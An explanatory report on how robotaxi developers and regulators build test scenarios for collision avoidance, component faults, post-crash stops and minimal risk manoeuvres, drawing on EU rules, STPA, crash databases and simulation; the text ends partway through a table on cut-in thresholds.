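# Testing how robotaxis respond to accidents, faults and emergency stops before they open to the public

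## What a driverless taxi must do when something goes wrong

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. By August 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was deploying robotaxis to 15 US cities. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the cars kept running into situations for which they had no scripted response. Zoox and Tesla are expanding too. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. Before a service opens to the public, its developer has to find out what the car will do when a crash is about to happen or has happened, when a part fails, and when the car has to stop immediately. Public authorities then have to decide whether the developer's evidence is good enough. Both look for weak points, meaning situations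 or components where testing shows that the service is likely to respond badly.

The tests examine the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver. The task includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. An ADS drives only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which its developer designed it, such as certain streets, weather and hours. Both definitions come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the European Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended that regulation in March 2026 but did not change these definitions.

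### Nobody on board to take over

Many private cars can already steer and brake by themselves for long stretches, with a person in the driver's seat who is responsible for the result. These systems are usually sorted by level, and *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* bases the levels on who has which role. The system's design determines the role, regardless of what the person is doing. Someone who negligently stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

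At Level 3 the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over. Robotaxis belong at Level 4, where the system itself must bring the car to a safe stop if the trip cannot continue. SAE International (2021), the engineering body that defines the levels, also counts crash avoidance as part of the automated driving system (ADS) for any system that performs the complete driving task. The developer of a driver-assistance feature can rely on a human to notice a problem. A robotaxi developer cannot, and an undetected problem can be as dangerous as failed brakes, so the ADS has to detect the problem, respond to it and reach a safe stop.

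Robotaxi companies keep people on call to provide remote assistance, which means advising the car or authorising its actions from outside while the system keeps driving. EU law calls such a person a remote intervention operator. The operator may ask the ADS to begin a safe stop, change the route, or confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the car stands still. After a safe stop, the operator may also ask the car to move to a better spot nearby at 6 km/h or less. The operator may never drive the car. Remote assistance is useful once the car has stopped, but it can do almost nothing in the last second before a collision. It can also fail, and where an ADS depends on it, the European Commission requires developers to include failures of the remote link in their test scenarios.

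### One ride, three events

Picture a taxi with one passenger, travelling at 50 km/h along a city street on a dry afternoon.

Suppose a car doing 30 km/h pulls in from the next lane, 6 metres ahead of a taxi doing 50 km/h. The usual measure of urgency is time to collision (TTC), the time left before two road users meet if neither changes speed or path. For a car straight ahead, TTC is the gap divided by the difference in speed. Six metres at a closing speed of 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, gives about 1.1 seconds. Within that time the ADS has to detect the car, predict that the paths will meet, and brake or steer away. If it succeeds, the ride continues, because nothing in the taxi has broken. EU rules require the ADS to avoid collisions that a developer could reasonably foresee and to reduce the harm in the rest. It must not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put those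 inside the taxi ahead of those outside.

Ten minutes later the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, stops sending data because a connector has worked loose. The loose connector is a fault, an abnormal condition. The missing data is a failure, the loss of intended behaviour that the fault causes. Testers distinguish the two because a fault can be present for weeks before it causes a failure. The ADS now has to diagnose the problem and work out whether it can still perform the whole driving task. With enough other sensors, it may be able to drive on safely. If it cannot or should not continue, it has to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which is meant to bring the car safely to a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable, stopped state. EU law calls for a stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and sets a target for how hard the car may brake.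 The ADS must also warn the passenger, other road users and any remote operator. The car may leave the MRC only once its self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone.

The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" does not fully settle how good a stop has to be, and UNECE's *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026), written for new United Nations rules on automated driving, uses "mitigated risk condition" instead. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) illustrates the problem with two cars that both stop in a live traffic lane. One has a broken driveshaft, and no driver, human or automated, could have brought it to the shoulder. The other lost critical sensors when it hit a deer. It still has working wheels and a clear road, and it is stopped in the lane only because its ADS can no longer detect the way to the shoulder.

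The essay therefore separates an "attainable" condition, the best that the ADS can reach in its present state, from an "expected" condition, which depends on the road and the rest of the car but not on the state of the ADS. A system that reaches only the attainable condition has failed, even if nobody is to blame. Without a minimum like this, the requirement becomes circular. If the MRC is whatever stop the car can manage, every car that can stop passes, and the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. The essay acknowledges a drawback, which is that someone has to draw a line between the ADS and the rest of the car, and it is unclear which side a brake actuator belongs on. For testing, though, the stricter reading seems right, because when a taxi loses its lidar and stops in the lane beside an empty shoulder, its developer has found a weak point.

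Now suppose that the taxi is still on its way to the kerb when a van hits it from the side. The ADS has to detect the impact, stop, and aim for an MRC. Under the EU rules, it may not resume normal driving until an operator or self-checks confirm that the car is in a safe state. The passenger needs a way out and, if the design includes remote operators, a way to call one. The operator needs camera views of the cabin and the surroundings. The ADS now has less reliable information than at any earlier point of the ride, since the lidar is already out and the van may have broken other sensors. Someone may also be lying next to the car, and even a short, slow move to a better stopping place could injure them. A test therefore has to check whether the taxi moves at all, as well as where it ends up.

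Avoiding crashes, handling faults and responding after a crash depend on different parts of the system, so a taxi that brakes well every time another vehicle cuts in may still drive off after a collision.

### Nominal, critical and failure scenarios

Testers turn events like these into scenarios. A scenario is a described sequence of situations used to test whether the system drives safely. The University of Warwick's *Test Scenario* calls it a virtual "what if" situation. The European Commission sorts scenarios into three classes. Nominal scenarios cover ordinary, foreseeable traffic in the ODD. Critical scenarios require emergency action and include rare traffic situations, heavy rain, low sun shining into the cameras, human error and miscommunication. In failure scenarios, part of the ADS or the car has failed, and the ADS may carry on normally or switch to emergency operation, depending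 on whether enough safety remains.

The ride fits these classes only roughly. The Commission's table of nominal events includes a vehicle cutting in, with yielding, slowing and stopping among the proper responses. That suits a gap of 40 metres, but at 6 metres the same event is critical, so the class depends on the numbers as much as on the type of event. The collision with the van has no class of its own. The duty to stop after an accident appears in a single clause of the rules on critical scenarios, although a car that has just been hit from the side may well have failed parts too. A developer who works through the classes one by one could easily miss the combination of events in this ride, a crash during a safe stop that a failed sensor made necessary.

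### From a sentence to a test case

"A car cuts in" is enough for a discussion between engineers and far too little for a simulator. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, traced the problem to the development process itself. Experts who look for hazards need plain language, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of values, and a repeatable test needs exact values in a form that a machine can read. No single description does all of that. Their answer was to write each scenario at three levels. A functional scenario is in words, a logical scenario gives ranges for its parameters, and a concrete scenario is one case with every value fixed. For the cut-in they might look like this:

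| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a straight city street with two lanes in the same direction, a slower car moves from the next lane into the taxi's lane, ahead of the taxi. |
| Logical | Taxi speed 30–60 km/h; speed of the other car 10–50 km/h; gap at the cut-in 3–30 m; the taxi is the faster of the two. |
| Concrete | Taxi speed 50 km/h; speed of the other car 30 km/h; gap at the cut-in 6 m. |

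Moving from words to ranges takes care because every term must become a parameter or a condition. In an example from Menzel and his co-authors, a car follows a truck through a motorway curve, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is always greater than the car's. The ranges can also include probabilities for how often each value occurs on real roads, and parameters can be linked, for example so that tighter curves have wider lanes. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a carmaker that used this scheme to specify logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system.

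Dividing the ranges in the table's logical scenario into speed steps of 5 km/h and gap steps of 1 metre gives 1,344 concrete scenarios. Adding five grades of road grip would make that 6,720. Finer steps increase the number without limit, as Menzel and colleagues point out, so developers have to choose which cases to run.

A concrete scenario becomes a test only when someone defines what behaviour counts as a pass. The EU rules do this for cut-ins. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, a taxi with belted passengers must avoid the crash if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is above 0.71 seconds and the other car was visible shortly beforehand. The case in the table has a time to collision of 1.1 seconds, so a collision there is a failure. At a gap of 3 metres, the time to collision falls to 0.54 seconds, and the rule no longer requires the taxi to avoid the crash.

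### Harm with nothing broken

The loose lidar connector is a functional safety problem. ISO 26262 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from systems that work as built but whose specification or performance is inadequate.

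In the cut-in example, if the sun is low behind the other car, the software could fail to pick out a pale car against the bright sky, even though the camera and computer work and the software runs as written. A diagnostic check would find no fault. ISO lists several causes of this kind, including an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly, a lack of robustness when sensor input varies, and unexpected behaviour from decision-making algorithms. It says these are especially relevant to systems that use machine learning. The EU regulation has a closely related category called operational safety.

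A June 2026 recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis may be an example from the road. It followed several incidents in which the cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). A car with every part in working order could do that if its software did not treat the ramp as closed.

The boundary between the two standards is not perfectly sharp. ISO accepts that a gap in the specification could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but it treats the two separately because their remedies and tests differ. An engineer can study a malfunction by unplugging the lidar and observing what happens. But a difficult situation, such as low sun on a pale car, can be tested only after someone has thought of it or encountered it on the road.

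### The evidence available before launch

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe an assessment method from the United Nations that combines virtual tests, tests on a proving ground, tests on public roads and an audit, with monitoring once the service is running. Developers add their own hazard analysis and work on test rigs. Before launch, then, the evidence comes from these sources:

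- Hazard analysis records what experts expect could go wrong, before any car has moved.
- Simulation shows how the driving software responds to very large numbers of scenarios in a modelled world.
- Test rigs show how real computers and components behave in the laboratory, including under fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault in software or hardware to see how the system responds.
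- Closed-track tests show how the complete car handles an event that the testers have staged.
- Supervised road trials show how the car copes with real traffic that nobody has staged, with a person on hand to intervene.
- Audits show whether the developer follows the safety procedures that it has put on paper.

Each source of evidence depends on others. Simulation is fast and endangers nobody, but its results are only as reliable as its models of sensors, vehicles and people. Op den Camp and de Gelder want track and road tests to check those models.

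The developer combines the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its stated conditions. Under EU law, a risk is unreasonable if it is greater than that of a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. The UN rules of June 2026 are also based on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). These rules are not yet in force, as the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months from 30 July to object.

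For a precise requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the safety case can list every test and its result. A broad requirement, such as causing no collision that the developer could have foreseen and prevented, takes more argument, because someone must first establish which collisions those are. For both kinds, the developer must also show scenario coverage, the share of relevant situations that the tests have exercised by some stated measure. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of situations that an ADS may meet in its lifetime virtually infinite, so a long list of passed tests is weak evidence unless the developer explains how the scenarios were chosen.

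## Where test scenarios come from: hazard analysis, crash records and expert lists

Developers choose most of their scenarios before they run any test. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), from the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport (DGITM), lists four sources: the design of the service, accident records, risk analysis, and driving on roads or in simulation. Design documents cover the taxi's everyday tasks, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. Accident records show what has already gone wrong, mostly for human drivers. Risk analysis adds problems that engineers can foresee without driving, and driving reveals events that nobody had thought of.

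Searching for hazards can expose a weak point before any car has moved. For example, engineers might write down "a person is lying against the rear wheel" and find that none of them can name a sensor that would detect that person.

### Starting from a broken part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with each component, list the ways it can fail, and trace how each failure would affect the car and people nearby. They record the results in a table. Most versions also rate how severe the effect is, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how likely the car is to detect it in time. For a loose lidar connector, the row would contain the failure (no distance data), the effect (the ADS has to judge gaps from its other sensors) and the means of detection (a check for missing data). A severe effect with no means of detection is a weak point. Engineers can also easily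 turn rows into fault-injection tests.

In fault tree analysis, an engineer puts the accident at the top of a diagram and works backwards through its possible causes. Causes that must occur together go under an AND gate, and causes that are each sufficient go under an OR gate. For example, suppose a taxi can drive over someone who has fallen beside it only if its object detector loses the person and a separate impact sensor also misses the fall. If the detector fails in 1 such case in 1,000 and the impact sensor in 1 in 100, both fail in 1 in 100,000, provided the two failures are independent. But someone who slides slowly down the side of the car is hard for either system to detect. In the worst case, the impact sensor misses every fall that the detector misses, and the combined rate is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher.

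Both methods work best for component failures. *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, from the University of Warwick, criticises fault trees for treating a complex system as a set of independent components with linear relationships. Real systems have feedback loops, so one cause can alter another. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) contrasts fault trees with a newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which focuses on unsafe interactions between components.

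### Starting from a dangerous command

In STPA, engineers look for commands that would be dangerous in some context, whether or not anything has broken. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the premise from the method's handbook that accidents can come from "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed". Leveson and Thomas wrote that handbook, *STPA Handbook* (2018), for people starting to use the method on real projects. A single hazard, the taxi moving off while a person is beneath or beside it, is enough to show the method's four steps.

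Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, here death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of what each person or system controls and what feedback they receive. The ADS controls the motor, brakes and steering, and receives sensor data. A remote operator can authorise the ADS to continue, and receives camera images over a mobile link.

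The third step is to go through each command and find the contexts that make it unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the command "move off", they might look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The ADS moves off while a person is beneath or beside the taxi. |
| Not given when needed | The ADS leaves the taxi standing on a level crossing. |
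| Too early, too late or out of order | After an impact, the ADS moves off before it or an operator has checked the space around the taxi. |
| Continued too long or stopped too soon | The ADS keeps pulling away after a wheel has met an obstruction. |

An entry of this kind has to include the context. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of a computer that commands a shift to "park" while the vehicle is moving, a command that would be harmless at a standstill.

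Engineers then reverse each entry to get a rule. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, uses the pattern "Controller X shall not provide" a command under a given condition. Here the rule is that the ADS shall not command the taxi to move off while a person is beneath or beside it. Other entries produce rules that require an action. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) found 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated vehicle, and one of the resulting rules requires the system always to supply a valid trajectory while driving on a highway. A taxi that has just hit someone could satisfy that rule by driving to the shoulder, but break the rule against moving off. Finding such a conflict on paper is useful because someone then has to decide which rule takes priority.

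The last step is to explain why the controller might issue the dangerous command. Usually its process model, meaning its internal picture of the world, is wrong in a way that makes the command look safe. Two real cases show what can cause this hazard.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the robotaxi began another manoeuvre almost at once, without giving remote staff time to assess the situation. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) attributes the manoeuvre to the automated driving system (ADS), which wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and was designed to pull over after one. The robotaxi dragged the woman 20 feet (about 6 metres). A side camera showed part of her legs throughout, but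 the ADS did not recognise that a person was trapped or connect its slipping wheels with a body. The paper suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because its cars had been criticised for blocking traffic.

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit an unoccupied, stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell next to it. The robotaxi then began to move, but did not touch the rider again. Zoox told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that at speeds below 0.5 metres per second, its software could fail to detect a person lying in certain places right beside the vehicle.

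Neither account gives a broken component as the cause, so an FMEA of the parts might well have left out both events. That doesn't mean STPA would have found them in advance, because it is easy to fill in causes after an accident. The Warwick paper cites studies in which STPA found more flaws than other methods, but one of them is a thesis on electric power steering, which is very different from a robotaxi.

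### From the hazard to a test

A cause is still not a test. In the Warwick framework, a hazard-based test scenario has six components, and for the fallen scooter rider they could be filled in as follows:

| Component | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenery | A flat city junction with one lane in each direction |
| Environment | Daylight, dry road, working mobile link |
| Dynamic elements | A dummy on a scooter hits the taxi at walking pace and falls beside the front wheel |
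| Additional context | The taxi is stationary, the ADS is active and the lane ahead is clear |
| Stimulating point | A tester deletes the fallen person from the list of objects that the ADS is tracking |
| Pass criteria | The taxi stays still until the person has left or an operator has confirmed that the space is empty; the ADS does not treat a lost track as proof that the person has gone |

The stimulating point is the trigger for the suspected cause. In the paper's example, testers inject code that lights the "ADS active" lamp while the ADS is off, to see whether a safety driver is misled and fails to brake. The pass criteria come from reversing the mistaken belief and the reason for it.

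Engineers need to run the scooter test both with the deletion, to check whether the taxi has a backup when its tracking fails, and without it, to check whether the tracking fails at all. For a logical scenario, they would add ranges for details such as the person's position around the car, the distance from the bodywork, and how long the person lies there before the lane clears. Zoox's remedy addresses similar problems. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the update improved the tracking of nearby pedestrians and prevents the car from moving when someone is close.

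The Warwick researchers applied their framework to a Level 4 prototype and obtained 635 test scenarios, 276 of them about the brake pedal. All 635 concern the safety driver, who will not be in the car once the service opens. The paper calls the tests "smart miles", in contrast to the 11 billion miles needed to prove safety according to an earlier estimate. But it does not report how many problems the 635 scenarios uncovered, so the comparison is hard to judge.

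STPA also depends heavily on the people doing it. A German study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), used it to look for circumstances that trigger hazards without any malfunction. The third step relied heavily on the analysts, who had to derive the unsafe commands directly from the hazard and the control diagram. The analysis also produced many scenarios, because STPA separates several types of cause at each point in the diagram. Software can do some of this work. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines STPA with a conventional hazard and risk assessment in an algorithm that generates scenarios from driving contexts and unsafe commands. People still have to supply the contexts, so the algorithm won't generate scenarios with a person on the ground unless someone enters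 that context.

### Crash records

Analysts can use crash records to find scenarios they did not think of. Investigators reconstruct each crash and assign it to a type. A tester can then use that type as a functional scenario and set its parameter ranges from the recorded speeds and angles. DGITM suggests using the French database VOIESUR, the German GIDAS, the international IGLAD and the records of the US regulator, NHTSA.

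VOIESUR contains French accidents from 2011. DGITM considers it representative of motorways and similar divided roads but less so of cities, where pedestrians and cyclists are involved in other kinds of accident. Robotaxi developers mostly need the city data. Apart from the catch-all "other", the classification also has no pedestrian code for a stopped car that starts again with someone underneath. It has codes for a pedestrian lying on the ground after another vehicle has hit them and for a person, usually drunk, stretched out on the road, but both involve a vehicle that arrives on the scene.

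Crash reports from automated cars are more relevant but no less skewed. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) summarises an analysis by Wang and colleagues, who sorted 484 crashes reported to the California motor vehicle department from 2018 to 2022 into 24 pre-crash situations. In some of these crashes, a human was driving the automated car. In 56 per cent of the crashes in automated mode, a conventional vehicle following the automated car caused the collision, more than double the proportion for conventional cars.

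A tester who ranked scenarios by frequency would therefore start with the taxi being hit from behind. These collisions are worth testing, especially if the taxi brakes in ways that surprise people, but less than 1 per cent of them carried a major risk to the vehicle. Technical faults hardly appear in the ranking. A failure of the automated driving system falls into "other", the last of the 24 categories, which also includes minor damage such as paintwork scratched by an opening door.

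### Recorded driving and near misses

Crash databases leave out accidents that somebody prevented, for example by waving a cyclist through at a narrow gap. DGITM wants developers to collect these near misses because drivers and other road users often avoid crashes by reacting to each other, and the same situation could end in a collision if an ADS replaced one of the drivers.

Continuous recordings from ordinary driving also show how often each situation occurs, which testers call its exposure. For each scenario, Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply the exposure by the probability of a crash, estimated in simulation, and by the severity of the likely injuries. Adding the results for all scenarios in the ODD gives an estimate of the risk. For example, if a close cut-in occurs once every 1,000 km and leads to a crash in 1 of every 10,000 simulated cases, that scenario would contribute one crash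 every 10 million km.

The estimate is least reliable for rare events, because even a long recording may contain only two or three of them, or none. Recordings of human drivers also contain no minimal risk manoeuvres, so they cannot show how people behave around a driverless car that has stopped in a lane with its hazard lights on. That information has to come from trials with automated cars.

### Describing a scene in layers

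Accident files, sensor recordings and engineers' hazard tables are very different kinds of documents, so testers combine their contents by describing every scene in the same layers. A common scheme has separate layers for the road (its lanes, surface and signs), temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and communications such as the mobile link to a remote operator.

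Testers generate a scenario by picking a value from each layer, for example a two-lane street, roadworks, a cyclist, low sun and a lost mobile link. A taxi might handle each of these separately, but when they occur together, it may need an operator's help with the roadworks and be unable to reach one.

DGITM uses a small number of independent layers so that their values combine easily, although even plain lane-keeping, with no dangerous act by anyone else, produces 896 scenarios. It then compares the scheme with accident files and other sources. If a recorded event doesn't fit the scheme, a layer or a value is missing. The fallen scooter rider would require "lying down" as a value for people and "stopped after an impact" as a value for the taxi. Once testers add these, combining them with the other values also produces scenarios with a person lying beside a taxi in the dark, on a slope or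 behind a parked bus. One accident can therefore lead to many tests, most of them for accidents that have not happened yet.

The order in which testers combine movements and surroundings affects the result. For collisions, DGITM recommends starting with the movements of the two road users and then adding the surroundings. For situations that call for general caution, such as a crowd outside a stadium, the place matters more than any one person's movements, so the tester should start with the place.

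The Japanese car industry's SAKURA project instead builds scenarios around whatever could stop the car from seeing something: limited sensors, the shape of the road, other traffic, or rain, fog and low sun. In a cut-out, for instance, the car ahead changes lanes and suddenly reveals a stationary vehicle it had been hiding. The approach covers failures of perception well, but the Cruise accident shows its limit, because the camera did capture the woman's legs.

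Two international standards cover parts of this work. ISO 34502 uses matrices to generate test scenarios. One matrix combines the type of road section with the manoeuvre of the car under test, and another combines the positions of surrounding vehicles with their movements. Annexes cover blind spots and hazards to vehicle control, such as road curvature and natural phenomena. ISO 34505, published on 30 June 2025, covers the next stage, which is scenario evaluation and test case generation. BSI, the British standards body, publishes its edition as *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025).

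### The French lists and the severity envelope

An authority cannot read through every combination, so a short list is attractive. On 5 September 2024 DGITM held a seminar to find out what such a list could achieve. Officials from the transport and interior ministries took part, along with the technical organisations UTAC and SystemX. They wrote functional scenarios in seven families:

- manoeuvres that examiners commonly assess in driving tests
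- situations that are frequent in accident data
- conflicts at intersections
- encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people away from intersections
- secondary accidents, in which a response to one road user endangers another
- situations that call for extra caution
- courtesy, such as slowing down at a puddle so as not to splash people on the pavement

The participants came up with scenarios that were not on the existing lists. DGITM, however, uses its own list only as a check on the developer. If the developer has not considered a listed family of scenarios that belongs to the taxi's ODD, the authority has good reason to suspect that other foreseeable situations are missing too. Passing every scenario on the list would not prove the taxi safe. If passing counted as proof, the regulator would become responsible for choosing the right scenarios instead of the developer.

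Within each family, the developer would identify a "severity envelope", the set of most extreme cases that the taxi must handle. A safe response to these cases should guarantee a safe response to everything inside the envelope. This is plausible for a cut-in, since a taxi that copes with a gap of 6 metres at a closing speed of 20 km/h ought to cope with 10 metres at the same speed. The authority could then test a random sample of cases from inside the envelope.

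The method works only if the developer knows which conditions are more extreme. DGITM mentions lower speed and better visibility as examples of less extreme conditions. But the Zoox software lost track of a person on the ground when the car was stationary or nearly so, and Zoox reported that the risk did not occur at higher speeds. Tests at the fast end of the range would have missed the defect. A developer can treat "almost stationary" as another extreme, but only after someone has suspected a problem there. Random tests inside the envelope are therefore useful, since they can reveal that the developer has drawn it wrongly.

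DGITM says that general methods for generating scenarios "do not genuinely provide safety demonstrations". These methods cannot verify that the developer has included every reasonably foreseeable situation, that the design has a response to each one, or that the response is safe enough. A finite list can help an authority check the first two points, but the third requires tests with pass criteria.

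### Ten scenarios or fifty

The EU regulation has a minimum set of about ten scenarios, while the US list, which NHTSA developed in 2018, has about 50. According to DGITM's summary, the EU scenarios include changing lanes, turning, hard braking by the vehicle ahead, pedestrians who may step into the road, and joining or leaving a motorway.

The numbers are not directly comparable because the EU's entries are broader than the US ones. DGITM's table of the US list contains 46 scenarios in six groups: merging, following another vehicle, pulling over for passengers, passing a stopped school bus, meeting an oncoming vehicle that drifts across, and pedestrian crossings. Many differ only in speed or in the gap between vehicles. When DGITM broke down the EU regulation's more detailed scenarios in the same way, it counted 60, so the European list is not really shorter.

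A more important difference is that the EU set is only a minimum. Slides from DG GROW, the European Commission's department for industry, present it separately from an appendix on methods for generating further scenarios relevant to the ODD. The developer must use such methods to cover foreseeable critical situations and failures, and document how it did so. For accidents and faults, this duty matters more than the minimum set, because that set consists almost entirely of traffic scenarios.

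### Shared databases

No single developer drives on enough roads to collect every scenario. Safety Pool, a database managed by the University of Warwick, lets organisations exchange scenarios across countries and use them for benchmarking. The university describes it as the world's largest public database for automated driving tests. Other scenario databases include StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center. Most databases cover a limited area and have their own formats. As a result of the different formats, a scenario from one database may not work with tools built for another.

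The European research project SUNRISE responded with a federation layer, software that lets a user search several databases at once. A follow-up project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how completely the results cover a given ODD and developing tools to document each search so that someone else can reconstruct it. An authority could then check whether a developer searched for everything in its ODD or only for the easy parts. But pooling databases doesn't fill a gap that all of them share, and a person lying under a stationary car is probably rare in every one.

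When scenarios are shared, developers can also tune their software to the ones they know in advance. DGITM's *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023) recommends drawing parameter values at random to make such tuning harder, but acknowledges that more random sampling means more work.

### What the lists leave thin

The French family of secondary accidents has 30 entries, and several describe the aftermath of a crash. In one, a pedestrian is standing or lying on the road after two other cars have collided. In another, a crash throws a vehicle into the next lane. Nothing has hit the taxi itself in any of the 30.

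Elsewhere in the French work, DGITM's general driving duties from the highway code include safety checks before restarting after an abnormal stop, and an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre with a vulnerable road user immediately next to the vehicle. Either could have led a developer to consider the Zoox or Cruise case. But each is a one-line prompt that doesn't specify positions, postures or types of impact, so a developer could satisfy it with a single easy test.

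DGITM reprints UN requirements from the preparatory work for the new global rules. They resemble the EU duty to stop after a collision and check before driving on. The check concerns "the safe operational state of the ADS vehicle", which on a narrow reading means only the car, so a taxi with working brakes and sensors might pass even with a person underneath it. Test scenarios for this requirement should cover the space under and around the taxi as well as its components.

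Faults get even less coverage. DGITM's 2022 method leaves out technical failures and cases where remote intervention causes the danger. The detailed EU scenarios include a lane change during a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the minimum set contains no sensor or brake failure. A British list from 2017 mentions burst tyres and jack-knifing lorries, but only as things that happen to other vehicles. The choice of faults to test is therefore largely up to each developer and its hazard analysis, so two companies could present very different selections to the same authority.

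The lists also describe one taxi at a time. The French list includes a broken traffic light at an intersection, but not a whole fleet meeting broken lights across a city while the mobile network is down. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut and disrupted communications left Waymo robotaxis standing at several intersections. In response, Pimentel and Guska (2026) applied STPA to a fleet in *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*. They added congestion and blocked emergency services to the losses, and overloaded remote operators to the causes. One of the unsafe commands they identified is an operator telling a taxi that a red light is green. Their analysis came after the blackout, so it doesn't prove that STPA would have predicted it. It does yield a requirement that developers can test before launch, namely that each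 taxi has fallback rules for when it asks for help and nobody answers.

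## Simulated collisions: can the taxi avoid the crash?

Once a developer sets every value in a scenario, a computer can run it without endangering anyone. The simulator sends the taxi's driving software data from a modelled street, calculates how the car would move in response to the software's steering and braking commands, and updates the street. It repeats this cycle many times per simulated second until the taxi has stopped, driven clear or hit something. Developers rely heavily on these simulations because they can't stage thousands of near collisions with real cars each time the software changes.

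### Building the street

The simplest simulation replays a log of a real drive, including the sensor data and the positions of everyone nearby, to a new version of the software. This works well as long as the new version drives as the old one did. If it brakes a second earlier, the recorded images no longer match the taxi's position. The car behind also carries on exactly as it did in the log and runs into the taxi, a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided.

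Closed-loop simulation solves the first problem by recalculating the sensor data after every move the taxi makes. Solving the second requires the other road users to react as well. In August, Waymo (2026) described simulations in which the surrounding traffic responds when the company's software swerves or brakes to avoid an aggressive lane change. The outcome then also depends on the software that controls the simulated road users, and an error in that software can cause a false crash or hide a real weakness.

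Logs are especially useful when a trained operator took over from the ADS during a road trial, because the trial itself doesn't show what the ADS would have done. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated such events as if the operator had not intervened, and published every predicted contact along with the real ones.

Developers can also record a harmless event and make it dangerous afterwards. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe how Waymo's test drivers acted out conflicts on a closed track while keeping a safe distance. Engineers could then change the positions or speeds of the other vehicles in the recording so that the taxi had to brake or swerve urgently. When a conflict was too dangerous or impractical to act out, such as one at high speed or with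 a tram, the engineers built the whole scene synthetically and modelled the range, field of view and noise of the real sensors.

The newest method generates the sensor data with a world model, a neural network that has learned from recordings how scenes change over time. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced one that builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or request additions such as snow or an elephant in plain language. They can also take a recorded drive and send the taxi along a different route. If the new route strays too far from the original, methods that only reconstruct the recorded scene break down because no camera captured what is there, but the world model can fill the gap with plausible content.

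### The EU rule for cut-ins

For some events the law sets the pass mark. The regulation that the European Commission issued in 2022 requires a taxi to avoid a car that cuts in if the time to collision (TTC) at that moment is above this threshold:

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, β is the hardest braking expected of the taxi under the rule, ρ is the delay before emergency braking begins, and τ is the time the brakes then take to reach full force. For a taxi with belted passengers, the rule sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the three terms are 1.16, 0.10 and 0.15 seconds, which add up to 1.41 seconds.

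A taxi braking at a constant β gains another v²/(2β) metres on the other car before their speeds match, and dividing that distance by v gives a time. During ρ, the gap shrinks at the full closing speed. While the brakes build up, they deliver half their final force on average, which adds about as much distance as starting to brake τ/2 seconds later.

Multiplying the threshold by the closing speed gives the gap above which the taxi has to avoid the crash:

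| Closing speed | Belted passengers | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s (4 m) | 1.32 s (7 m) |
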